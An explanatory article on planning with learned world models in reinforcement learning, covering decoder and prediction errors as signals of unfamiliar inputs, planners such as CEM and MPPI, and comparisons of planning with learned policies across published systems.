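# Planning with a learned world model in reinforcement learning, and decoder error as a sign of unfamiliar inputs

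## What are a world model and a decoder, and what does it mean for an agent to be out of distribution?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $x_t$ of that state, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and chooses an action $a_t$. It then receives the next observation $x_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_{t+1}$, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as high as possible.

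Many agents learn only a policy, but others also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from a state and an action. A robot with a world model can plan by testing a movement in the model before making it. After moving, the robot can compare the model's prediction with its sensor readings. If the model has predicted well for hours and suddenly predicts badly, the robot has probably encountered something absent from the model's training data, so the comparison can serve as a warning.

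### The parts of a world model

Raw observations are large and mostly redundant, so current world models usually work on a compressed version, the latent state $z_t$. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes a generic world model as a handful of functions. Simplified, and with the reward output that *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) includes in its agent DreamerV3, they are:

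- The encoder turns an observation into a latent state: $z_t = E(x_t)$.
- The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and an action: $\hat z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t)$.
- The decoder turns a latent state back into something observable: $\hat x_t = D(z_t)$.
- The reward output reads a predicted reward off the latent state: $\hat r_t = R(z_t)$.

A hat marks the model's estimate. A single image of a swinging arm does not show how fast the arm is swinging, so most models keep a memory of earlier observations and actions. Here $z_t$ includes that memory, which keeps the formulas short. $F$ often produces a probability distribution over next latent states, from which the model draws a sample.

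To predict further ahead, the model feeds its own output back in: $\hat z_{t+2} = F(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, and so on. Oh calls such an imagined sequence a rollout and a sequence of real interactions a trajectory.

A rollout doesn't use the decoder. $F$ and $R$ are enough to predict how much reward a series of actions would bring, and some systems leave the decoder out. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the example of MuZero, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without reconstructing observations. It is unsettled whether a decoder helps the agent act well. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a robot policy improved more when its world model had been trained with a decoder, whereas LeWorldModel, another 2026 system, planned better without one. The suggested explanation is that planning works better with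 compact states, while policy learning benefits from extra detail. That is a reasonable guess, but one comparison on one set of tasks doesn't establish it.

### Three errors, and what each one needs

Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and what comes back after encoding and decoding it:

$$e^{\text{rec}}_t = \| x_t - D(E(x_t)) \|^2$$

Computing decoder error requires only the current observation. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, explain why this error might measure unfamiliarity. According to the paper, designers keep the latent state about as small as the training data allow, so the decoder should reconstruct an input unlike those data poorly. But Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, warn that an expressive encoder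 and decoder can reproduce some unfamiliar inputs too well for the error to reveal them.

Prediction error is the difference between what the model predicted and what the agent later observed:

$$e^{\text{pred}}_{t+1} = \| x_{t+1} - D(F(E(x_t), a_t)) \|^2$$

We can compute this error only after the agent has acted, because it needs $x_{t+1}$. The same subtraction works for rewards, as $|\hat r_{t+1} - r_{t+1}|$, and over longer stretches. Domberg and Schildbach predict 16 steps ahead, wait for the 16 real steps to pass and average the absolute differences, so the full score for each moment is available only 16 steps later.

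Latent prediction error makes the comparison between latent states:

$$e^{\text{lat}}_{t+1} = \| E(x_{t+1}) - F(E(x_t), a_t) \|^2$$

It still needs the later observation, but no decoder. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) uses this gap to notice that an object has shifted in the middle of a robot's task. The weakness is plain from the formula: whatever the encoder throws away cannot show up in the error. ("Decoder error" is an umbrella term for reconstruction error and for prediction error on decoded outputs, and leaves latent prediction error out.)

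*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why the later observation matters. An agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes and on the right in the rest, and its camera shows the starting place correctly. Then left starts drop to 30% of episodes, and at the same time the camera begins to flip its images, so that right looks like left. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. Both the images and their proportions are familiar, so reconstruction error cannot reveal the change. Once the agent moves, the view shifts in the wrong direction, and prediction error can reveal the change.

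But while an agent is still choosing its action, there is no $x_{t+1}$ to subtract. Until it acts and observes the result, it can test an imagined future only against the model, by checking whether several models trained on the same data make similar predictions, or against the training data, by checking whether the imagined future resembles anything that really happened.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) ran a world model of a simulated maze forward on its own predictions and decoded the result into pictures. The early pictures matched the real run. By step 17 the imagined agent had drifted into a part of the maze that the real one never visited, though the latent states still looked plausible. To detect such errors, *MEND* adds a second network, trained only on real transitions, that scores how far an imagined next state lies from the states reachable from the current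 one. This checks the prediction against the training data and can catch errors such as a wall disappearing. But the score ignores the action, so it can do little to detect a next state that is reachable from the current one but not by the action taken.

### Kinds of shift

A situation is out of distribution (OOD) for a model when it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. To sort the ways this can happen, Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into factors. With $s'$ for the next state, and $x$ for the observation as before:

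$$p(s, x, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(x \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, x)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

From left to right, the factors cover where the agent is, what it observes, what it does, what happens next and what reward it gets.

A change in appearance alters $p(x \mid s)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a driving agent that was trained by day and now drives at night. The car and the road behave as before.

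Changed dynamics alter $p(s' \mid s, a)$. Domberg and Schildbach raised gravity by 50% for a simulated two-legged walker. It dropped to its knees and tripped again each time it tried to get up.

Faults in the robot itself affect the same two factors. A smudge on a camera lens changes what the robot sees but not the physics. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such a smudge distorts successive readings in the same way, unlike the independent random noise used in most earlier tests. A faulty actuator looks like new physics to the model, because the same command now produces a different movement. When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio in the elbow of a simulated arm, the forearm began to oscillate and the ball it was holding bounced around in its grip.

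An agent can also be out of distribution when its environment is unchanged but it reaches an unfamiliar state. In another of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a brief, sudden force pushed a lunar lander far to the right. The engines and gravity were the same as in training, but the lander had hardly ever been in that part of the image, and the model predicted that it would vanish. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this gap in coverage a distributional shift, since no factor has changed. The definition of OOD above still includes it, and a learned model lacks data for such states whether or not a factor has changed.

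The goal or the reward can also change. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved the goal in a robot manipulation task in *RobustRLlib*, a library for testing how well agents withstand shifts, and the score fell by about a quarter. If only the reward rule changes, every predicted observation can still be correct, so only the reward error, of these errors, can reveal the change.

(A warning about vocabulary: Nasvytis and colleagues use "semantic" for changes in the dynamics, while Chen and colleagues use it for changes in the look of a scene or in the task.)

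None of this measures how much an unfamiliar input harms an agent's performance. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring the camera images changed them by only 13% but cut the policy's performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

### Shifts that the agent causes

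Mittag and colleagues point out that every action an agent takes changes the state that follows, whereas a program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. Suppose a driving agent steers slightly wide and ends up closer to the verge than in any training run. Its next decision rests on less experience, so it is more likely to be poor and to take the agent somewhere even less familiar. The agent can therefore end up out of distribution even though the road itself has not changed.

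*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls this covariate shift, a mismatch between the data in training and in deployment. The usual remedies alternate between updating the policy and collecting new data in the states that the current policy reaches, sometimes with a human expert taking over to correct the robot. Planning adds to this mismatch because a planner searches for the action that scores best in the model, even if no training trajectory contains that action.

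### From a score to an alarm

Each error yields one number per time step. A designer picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the error exceeds it. Designers usually pick the threshold using clean data, in which nothing is wrong. For most of their detectors, Mittag and colleagues set it at a high percentile of the scores on clean data. For one detector, they use the largest score on clean data held back from training.

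A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and a missed change is one that never lifts the score above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed changes. Even a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores flags one clean step in a hundred, or about five false alarms in an episode of 500 clean steps.

AUROC measures how well a score separates normal from abnormal cases, without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three normal steps score 1, 2 and 3, and two abnormal steps score 2.5 and 4. The abnormal step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The maze detector of Alrasheed and colleagues reached up to 0.80 on imagined states, so at best it ranked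 about four in five pairs correctly.

The choice of normal cases also matters, because some scores rise gradually late in an episode even under normal conditions. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score after a change with the score of a clean run at the same time step.

AUROC doesn't measure how quickly a detector responds to a change. Detection delay does, as the number of steps between the start of a change and the alarm, but the treatment of missed changes can distort it. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the change begins at step 166 of at most 500, and a missed change counts as an alarm at the last step. A detector that never fires therefore gets a delay of at most 333 steps, so an average delay may not show whether a detector missed changes or was only slow to detect them. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), an earlier benchmark built on "anomaly detection by prediction failure",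 reports AUROC, delay and false alarm rate together, which is safer.

### Early history

Engineers used predictive models to control machines long before anyone learned such models from data. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to control theory in the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the model as equations or built a simulator by hand. By the 1980s, chemical plants and oil refineries were using controllers that predicted a short time ahead, acted, and then predicted again.

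Learned models appeared in the same decade. Several groups, among them Nguyen and Widrow in 1989, trained neural networks to predict the effects of actions, and in 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a controller with a recurrent network (one with a memory) that modeled its world. Richard Sutton's Dyna followed in 1991. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) credits it with the idea of learning behavior from experience simulated by a world model. Domberg and Schildbach trace the use of prediction error as a warning to a 2006 paper by Da Silva and colleagues, whose agent used errors in predicted states and rewards to recognize that its environment had changed.

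For a long time these methods suited only small problems. PILCO, from 2011, used a Gaussian process to learn to swing up a pendulum and ride a unicycle. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that works well with a few measurements but badly with long histories of images.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, made the approach work from raw pixels. They recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing game with random actions and trained an encoder and decoder on the images. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next latent state, and finally a controller with 867 parameters. The controller averaged 906 points when it used both the latent state and the recurrent network's memory, and 632 when it used the latent state alone. A score of 900 counts as solving the game. In a second game, a version of Doom, the controller trained entirely inside the model and then survived about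 1,100 time steps in the real game, where 750 were required. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the paper as a revival of Schmidhuber's 1990 design, with newer tools that made it practical.

Ha and Schmidhuber also noted that when the predictor does poorly, the agent has reached an unfamiliar part of the world. They proposed a curiosity reward for going there, whereas later safety work treats poor prediction as a reason to stop. Their racing controller mapped the latent state and the predictor's memory directly to an action, so it did not plan by comparing imagined futures.

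## How does an agent plan with a learned model, step by step?

An agent that compares imagined futures before it acts usually follows model-predictive control (MPC), which repeats one short cycle for as long as the agent runs:

1. Encode the latest observation: $z_t = E(x_t)$.
2. Propose many action sequences, each $H$ steps long ($H$ is the horizon).
3. Roll the world model forward through each sequence to get $\hat z_{t+1}, \dots, \hat z_{t+H}$.
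4. Score each imagined future.
5. Execute the first action of the best sequence and discard the rest.
6. Observe $x_{t+1}$ and return to step 1.

With a reward model, the planner looks for the sequence with the largest sum of predicted rewards,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,i-1} R(\hat z_{t+i}),$$

where $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Some agents have no reward model and receive a picture $x_g$ of the desired outcome instead. Their planner looks for the smallest cost

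$$C = \| \hat z_{t+H} - E(x_g) \|^2,$$

the squared distance in latent space between the end of the rollout and the goal.

The agent can't check either score against a real observation until step 6. MPC works without that check because it replans from wherever the agent ends up, whether or not the prediction was right.

### The cross-entropy method

When actions are continuous, like motor torques, step 2 can't list every sequence. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples some sequences and then narrows the search around the good ones. It keeps a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every action in the sequence, usually starting at 0 and 1, and repeats four operations:

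1. Draw $N$ sequences $A_1, \dots, A_N$ from Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with these means and standard deviations.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its cost $C_i$.
3. Keep the $K$ cheapest sequences, the "elites".
4. Refit the distribution to the elites:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in \text{elites}} A_i, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \operatorname{Std}_{i \in \text{elites}}(A_i).$$

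As the elites become more alike, $\sigma$ shrinks and the samples get closer together. After a fixed number of rounds, CEM returns the final $\mu$ as the plan.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 30 rounds of search, drawing 300 sequences of five model steps in each round and keeping the best 30. One plan can therefore take up to 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 model steps, the count that *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) gives. Even then, CEM may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and the search gets harder as the number of action dimensions grows.

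### A worked example

An agent stands at position 0, and its goal is position 3. In its model each action simply adds to the position, so $F(z, a) = z + a$. The cost is the squared distance to the goal after two actions. Suppose that the real system caps each move at 1 and that the model lacks this fact. CEM draws five candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted end | Predicted cost | True end | True cost |
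|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

The planner has only the predicted columns. It keeps the two cheapest candidates, (2, 0.5) and (2, 1.5), and averages them to (2, 1), which has a predicted cost of 0. (Both elites begin with 2, so $\sigma$ for the first action is now 0, and another round would try no other first action. Keeping 30 elites makes such early narrowing less likely.)

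The agent executes the action 2 and lands at 1 instead of the predicted 2, an error of 1. Nothing in the planner's calculations had revealed a problem before then. The model had even ranked some candidates in the wrong order. It predicted that (2, 0.5) would have a quarter of the cost of (1, 1), but the true cost was more than twice that of (1, 1). *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost. A wide search can make that gap large because it takes the model to states outside its training data, where model exploitation begins.

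The agent now replans from 1 and needs two actions that add up to 2. If the planner picks (1, 1), the agent moves to 2, as predicted. If it picks (2, 0), which has the same predicted cost, the agent also moves to 2, but the model predicted 3, so the error is 1 again. Replanning has corrected the agent's position without making the model more accurate.

Another problem with this cost is that it ignores *when* the agent arrives. From position 2, the plans (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a predicted cost of 0. A planner that picks (0, 1) stands still for one step, replans, and may well pick (0, 1) again. Bansal and colleagues found this behavior in a controller they had trained to plan with LeWorldModel, and called it "horizon-reset procrastination". They fixed it by training the controller to arrive on time.

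CEM may have the same problem. In Bansal and colleagues' tests on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, CEM succeeded in 90% of episodes when it carried out the whole five-step plan, but in only 34% when it replanned after every model step. CEM's cost function also depends only on the final state, so procrastination probably explains much of the drop, though they diagnosed it only in their own controller. Whatever the cause, replanning more often doesn't always help, even though it gives the agent fresher information.

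### Weighted averages and gradients

CEM counts all elites equally and ignores everything else. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead gives each sample a weight that falls off smoothly with its cost:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-(C_i - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-(C_j - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_i w_i A_i.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weighting favors the lowest-cost samples. In the example, with $\lambda = 1$, the two best candidates get a weight of 0.34 each, the two with a cost of 1 get 0.16 each, and (0, 1) gets less than 0.01. The resulting plan is about (1.67, 1.32), with a predicted cost close to 0. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the plan approaches CEM's (2, 1). Implementations vary. The *stable-worldmodel* library of Maes and colleagues updates only the mean and keeps the sampling width fixed. It can also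 restrict the weighting to the best few samples, which brings MPPI closer to CEM.

CEM and MPPI need nothing from the model except its predictions. Gradient-based planning also uses the model's derivatives. It starts from some action sequence $A$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, with step size $\eta$:

$$A \leftarrow A - \eta \, \nabla_A C.$$

In the example, the derivative of the cost with respect to either action is $2(a_1 + a_2 - 3)$. At the starting plan (0, 1), the derivative is −4, so a step size of 0.25 adds 1 to each action. This single update changes the plan to (1, 2), which has a predicted cost of 0, and requires no sampling.

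Learned models are rarely this smooth. The derivative has to pass back through every predicted step, and Maes and colleagues warn that over long horizons this can make the updates unstable or trap them in a poor local solution. One remedy in their library, GRASP, treats the intermediate latent states as extra variables to optimize and adds a penalty when they differ from the model's one-step predictions. It can then evaluate all the steps in parallel. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also uses gradients to plan through imagined latent futures.

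### What the systems predict, and when they search

All of these planners need a latent dynamics model and a way to score the outcomes it predicts. They differ in what else they train the latent state to predict, and in whether they search while acting.

PlaNet, from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), learned to control simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, from camera images. It trains an image decoder and a reward model together with its dynamics model. Because the decoder must reconstruct each image from the latent state, that state has to retain what is in the image. A second training term pulls the state predicted before an image arrives toward the state the encoder infers after seeing it.

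PlaNet chooses each action by running CEM, scoring each candidate action sequence by the sum of predicted rewards along a single rollout. It has no policy network and doesn't use the image decoder during the search. PlaNet gathers its own data, starting with random episodes and then alternating between training the model and using the partly trained model to plan new episodes.

PlaNet's latent state has a random part and a deterministic part. Hafner and colleagues explain that a purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures, so the planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. A purely random model has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps.

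Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) present in *Dream to Control*, can use the same world model but moves the work of choosing actions into training. It takes latent states from recorded experience and lets a policy network, the actor, act from each of them for $H$ imagined steps. A second network estimates a state's value $v$, the total reward still to come, so that rewards after the end of the rollout also count. A $k$-step estimate is

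$$V = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i \hat r_{t+i} + \gamma^k v(\hat z_{t+k}).$$

Dreamer averages such estimates for different values of $k$. Every part of the chain is a neural network, so training can backpropagate the derivative of $V$ through the dynamics into the actor. This resembles gradient-based planning, except that it updates the actor's weights instead of a single plan. When Dreamer acts, it encodes the observation and uses the actor's output, with no search.

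In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) train MuZero to predict the reward, the value and the policy (which moves a search would favor), rather than images. Its latent state only has to lead to accurate predictions of these three things, so it doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board.

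Because the actions in these games are discrete, MuZero can use a tree search. The search starts from the current latent state and adds one simulated move at a time. It uses the predicted policy to choose which branches to extend and the predicted value to estimate how good the resulting states are. MuZero then samples a move, with probabilities based on how often the search visited each one. Each search runs 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games.

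Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, take a similar approach to continuous control. They argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control, so TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and values, with no decoder. Unlike MuZero, it also has the latent prediction error in its training loss, so its imagined states do have to match the encodings of real ones. Its planner is MPPI, with the score

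$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i R(\hat z_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) + \gamma^H Q(\hat z_{t+H}, a_{t+H}),$$

where $Q$ is the value of taking an action in a state. This last term stands in for everything beyond the horizon, which makes short rollouts workable.

TD-MPC2 speeds up the search by drawing some candidate sequences from a learned policy and by starting each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. PlaNet instead starts from scratch each time to avoid getting stuck near an old plan. TD-MPC2's predecessor, described in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), also lengthens the horizon gradually early in training, because a long plan in an inaccurate model mostly reflects the model's mistakes. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) builds on TD-MPC2 to reduce the computation needed for planning.

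*DINO-WM* (2024) and LeWorldModel also don't use rewards. They learn from recorded observations and actions. To plan, they take a picture of the goal and use CEM to search for actions that minimize the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. The same model can therefore be used for many goals, as long as someone can supply a picture of each.

A model trained only to predict its own next latent state can map every image to the same vector, which makes its predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse. DINO-WM avoids it by keeping a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, fixed and training only the dynamics. LeWorldModel trains both parts, with a penalty that forces the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. It plans five model steps at a time, each covering five actions in the environment, and carries out all 25 actions before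 planning again.

The last column of this table lists the errors a monitor could compute after each action using only the system's existing parts.

| System | Trained to predict, besides dynamics | How it chooses an action | Errors available after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Images, reward | CEM | Image, latent, reward |
| Dreamer | Images, reward, value | Actor, no search | Image, latent, reward |
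| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Tree search | Reward |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, value | MPPI, helped by a policy | Latent, reward |
| DINO-WM | Nothing else | CEM | Latent |
| LeWorldModel | Nothing else | CEM | Latent |

### Does planning need a decoder?

It doesn't, since rollouts stay in latent space. PlaNet and Dreamer have image decoders only because reconstruction is a good training signal.

It is less clear how much that signal helps. Hafner and colleagues argue that reward prediction should be enough with a large and varied dataset, but that learning about images should help when data are limited and rewards are rare. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero made the model's predictions more faithful but hardly changed performance. This finding and the conflicting 2026 results on training with a decoder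 suggest that the benefit depends on the task and on how the agent uses the model.

A model without a decoder is harder to monitor because nobody can view its predictions or compare them with the raw observations. MuZero is the extreme case because its training does not require the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation, so a large gap between them may be normal. A monitor could still use the reward error, but in Go or chess the only reward is the result of the game, so there would be no error to measure until the last move.

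LeWorldModel has a usable latent prediction error, which Maes and colleagues tested in three simulated environments. When they teleported an object to a random place mid-run, the error rose clearly in all three. When they abruptly changed an object's color, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This lower sensitivity to color may be appropriate for moving a block, but it would be a problem for an agent whose task depends on color.

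### Decoders for inspection only

Researchers can also train a decoder after the world model is finished to see what the latent states contain. *DINO-WM* shows imagined images next to the real ones from when the agent carried out the plan. A decoder for LeWorldModel recovers the general layout of a scene but loses finer details, such as the angle of a robot's gripper.

A mismatch between a decoded prediction and the real image can come from the decoder or from the world model. Bansal and colleagues separate these by showing three pictures: the real image, the same image after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. In symbols,

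$$x_{t+1} - D(\hat z_{t+1}) = \underbrace{\left[x_{t+1} - D(E(x_{t+1}))\right]}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\left[D(E(x_{t+1})) - D(\hat z_{t+1})\right]}_{\text{world model}}.$$

The first bracket doesn't involve the dynamics, so any difference there comes from encoding and decoding. The second bracket is 0 whenever the predicted latent state is exactly right.

They applied this to a task in which an agent has to pass through a doorway into another room. The re-encoded images tracked the real ones throughout, so the decoder didn't cause any mismatch. The prediction was good for the first model step, but then the imagined agent stalled against the wall while the real one went through the door. The episode still succeeded, with the agent finishing 15.5 pixels from the target, just within the limit of 16. On PushT, the prediction drifted gradually. The decoder's images were blurry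 there, so Bansal and colleagues use them to judge the position of the block and don't treat the blur as evidence about the model.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a similar decoder to find out why a two-level planner failed. The upper level used CEM to choose an intermediate latent state, and the lower level then tried to reach it. Many of the chosen states decoded to diffuse images that did not match any arrangement of the block the agent could reach. Yet ordinary predicted states decoded almost as well as encodings of real images, with a structural similarity to the true image of 0.983 against 0.991, where 1 is identical. They concluded that the planner probably failed because of how it chose targets, not because the latent space had lost information.

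That inference is reasonable, but the 0.983 is weaker evidence than it looks. Caselli and colleagues trained the decoder partly on predicted latent states, with the *true* future image as the target. The decoder could therefore have learned to correct some of the model's recurring errors, which would hide those errors from a monitor.

Both groups kept their decoders out of the control loop. Running a decoder alongside the agent would make it possible again to compare the reconstructed image with the raw observation. This comparison could reveal things that latent prediction error can't, such as an unfamiliar object that the encoder ignores, because the object would be missing from the reconstruction.

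## Does planning at test time work, and does a more accurate model plan better?

An agent that plans at test time searches for actions after training has ended. The obvious alternative is a policy trained in advance on the same data. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two using recorded runs that contained observations and actions but no rewards. They built 23 datasets that varied in size, run length, run quality and how much of the environment the runs covered, and tested six methods.

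Only one of the six plans. PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model) trains an encoder and latent dynamics without a decoder, searches with MPPI and replans after every step. Its cost adds up the distance to the goal over the whole rollout,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \| E(x_g) - \hat z_{t+i} \|,$$

so it favors plans that arrive early. The other methods learn policies. Most of them take the goal as an extra input, and the simplest, GCBC, just imitates the recorded actions. HILP works differently. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy that can move through that space in any direction.

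### Good data, poor data and new mazes

In the first environment, an agent has to reach a random point in another room by passing through a door. The table gives success rates with 3 million recorded steps, first for good data and then for data in which no run goes through the door.

| Method | Good data | No run through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM (plans) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
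| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |

With plentiful good data, planning with PLDM came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest this is because PLDM learns only the dynamics, so it benefits less from runs that follow sensible routes. When the data included no runs through the door, PLDM came second but still failed about two times in three.

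Planning did better when data were scarce or of poor quality. With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM succeeded in almost half of the episodes, more than any other method. The goal-conditioned policies failed when the recorded runs were only 16 steps long, although the longest routes take about 90. Their training pairs each state with a goal from the same run, so it included no distant goals. PLDM needs only individual steps to learn the dynamics, and joins them into a route when it plans. HILP also worked with short runs.

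The clearest result for planning came from a second environment, a set of mazes in which the agent controls its acceleration. Every method reached 100% success when training and testing used the same maze. Sobal and colleagues then trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts and tested on new ones. Only PLDM reliably solved the new mazes, and it did so even after training on just five layouts. The policies got worse as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

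PLDM also adapted to a new task without retraining. Sobal and colleagues flipped the sign of the cost so that the agent would avoid a state instead of trying to reach it, and the agent evaded a pursuer better than one using HILP. The four goal-conditioned policies can't do this because they can only approach a goal.

The case for planning therefore depends mainly on its results with new layouts and new tasks. Both environments were simple, with a point moving around a plane. Evaluating PLDM took about 100 times as long as evaluating the policies.

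### Robots and simulated control

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested a planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, on real Franka robot arms in two labs, with no further training for either lab. Its average success rates in two pick-and-place tests were 80% and 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a robot policy trained in advance. The gap was small or absent in some other tests. Both systems scored 100% in one, and V-JEPA 2-AC scored 75% to Octo's 70% in another.

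The two systems also differ in their models and training, so this isn't a clean comparison between planning and policies. For pick-and-place, the planner also received a series of pictures of intermediate goals and switched between them after a fixed number of steps. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) had robots plan toward a single picture of the final state, without intermediate goals, in tasks that included grasping, lifting and pick-and-place. Larger models succeeded more often on the real robot. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

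V-JEPA 2-AC, RoboJEPA, LeWorldModel and PLDM are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict latent states instead of pixels. Terver and colleagues studied what makes such planners succeed. According to a survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), they found that the key is the combination of giving the model the actions and predicting in latent space.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues report that it completes a full plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It is faster mostly because its latent state uses about 200 times fewer tokens (the vectors that a transformer processes) per image. A second is acceptable when each plan covers 25 actions, but too slow for a robot that must replan ten times a second.

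The smaller model didn't plan worse overall. Its success rate on PushT was 18% higher than PLDM's, and it also beat DINO-WM there. DINO-WM did slightly better on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, and both PLDM and DINO-WM did better on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that their Gaussian penalty works poorly in an environment with so few degrees of freedom. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 87% on Two-Room, 96% on PushT and 74% on Cube for a model of this type.

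### When a policy does as well

Board games are the traditional case for planning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero in 2019, agents without a model were far behind in chess and Go, which require precise lookahead. But MuZero searches during training as well as during play, so we can't tell from its strength alone how much search at test time contributes.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* tested MuZero with parts of its search changed or removed. In most environments, search helped mainly during training, where it gave the policy better targets to imitate and produced more informative data. Shallow search often did as well as deep search. In unfamiliar situations, searching at test time helped only slightly, and only when the model was highly accurate.

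*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) suggests a likely reason. MuZero's model predicts poorly for policies unlike those it was trained on, which limits how far search can improve on the current policy. The learned policy partly compensates by steering the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate, but the search then mostly considers what the policy would have done anyway.

MuZero's model and PLDM's model learn different things, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with PLDM's success in new mazes. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and actions, mostly along the paths its own policy takes. PLDM's model used random actions in several layouts to learn how the agent moves, and that knowledge probably transfers better.

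*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares policies and planners more directly by giving them the same frozen world models. The researchers trained a network to propose a plan from the current state and the goal. They either executed a single proposal without checking it, which amounts to using a policy, or scored many proposals with the world model and picked the best. In some versions of the second method, they improved each proposal with five gradient steps before scoring it. Their baseline was a gradient planner that starts from random actions and takes up to 90 steps.

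| Task | One proposal, no planning | Gradient planner | Best of many proposals | Improved, then best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (two-level model) | 100% | 49.3% | 100% | 92.0% |
| FourRoom | 100% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PushT (two-level model) | 34.7% | 43.3% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| AntMaze | 44.7% | 67.6% | 78.7% | 89.1% |

On Cube, planning didn't help, and the gradient planner succeeded only half as often as the policy. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, planning from the proposals doubled the success rate. It used about 5 trillion arithmetic operations per episode, compared with 131 trillion for the gradient planner. A single proposal needed only 0.25 trillion.

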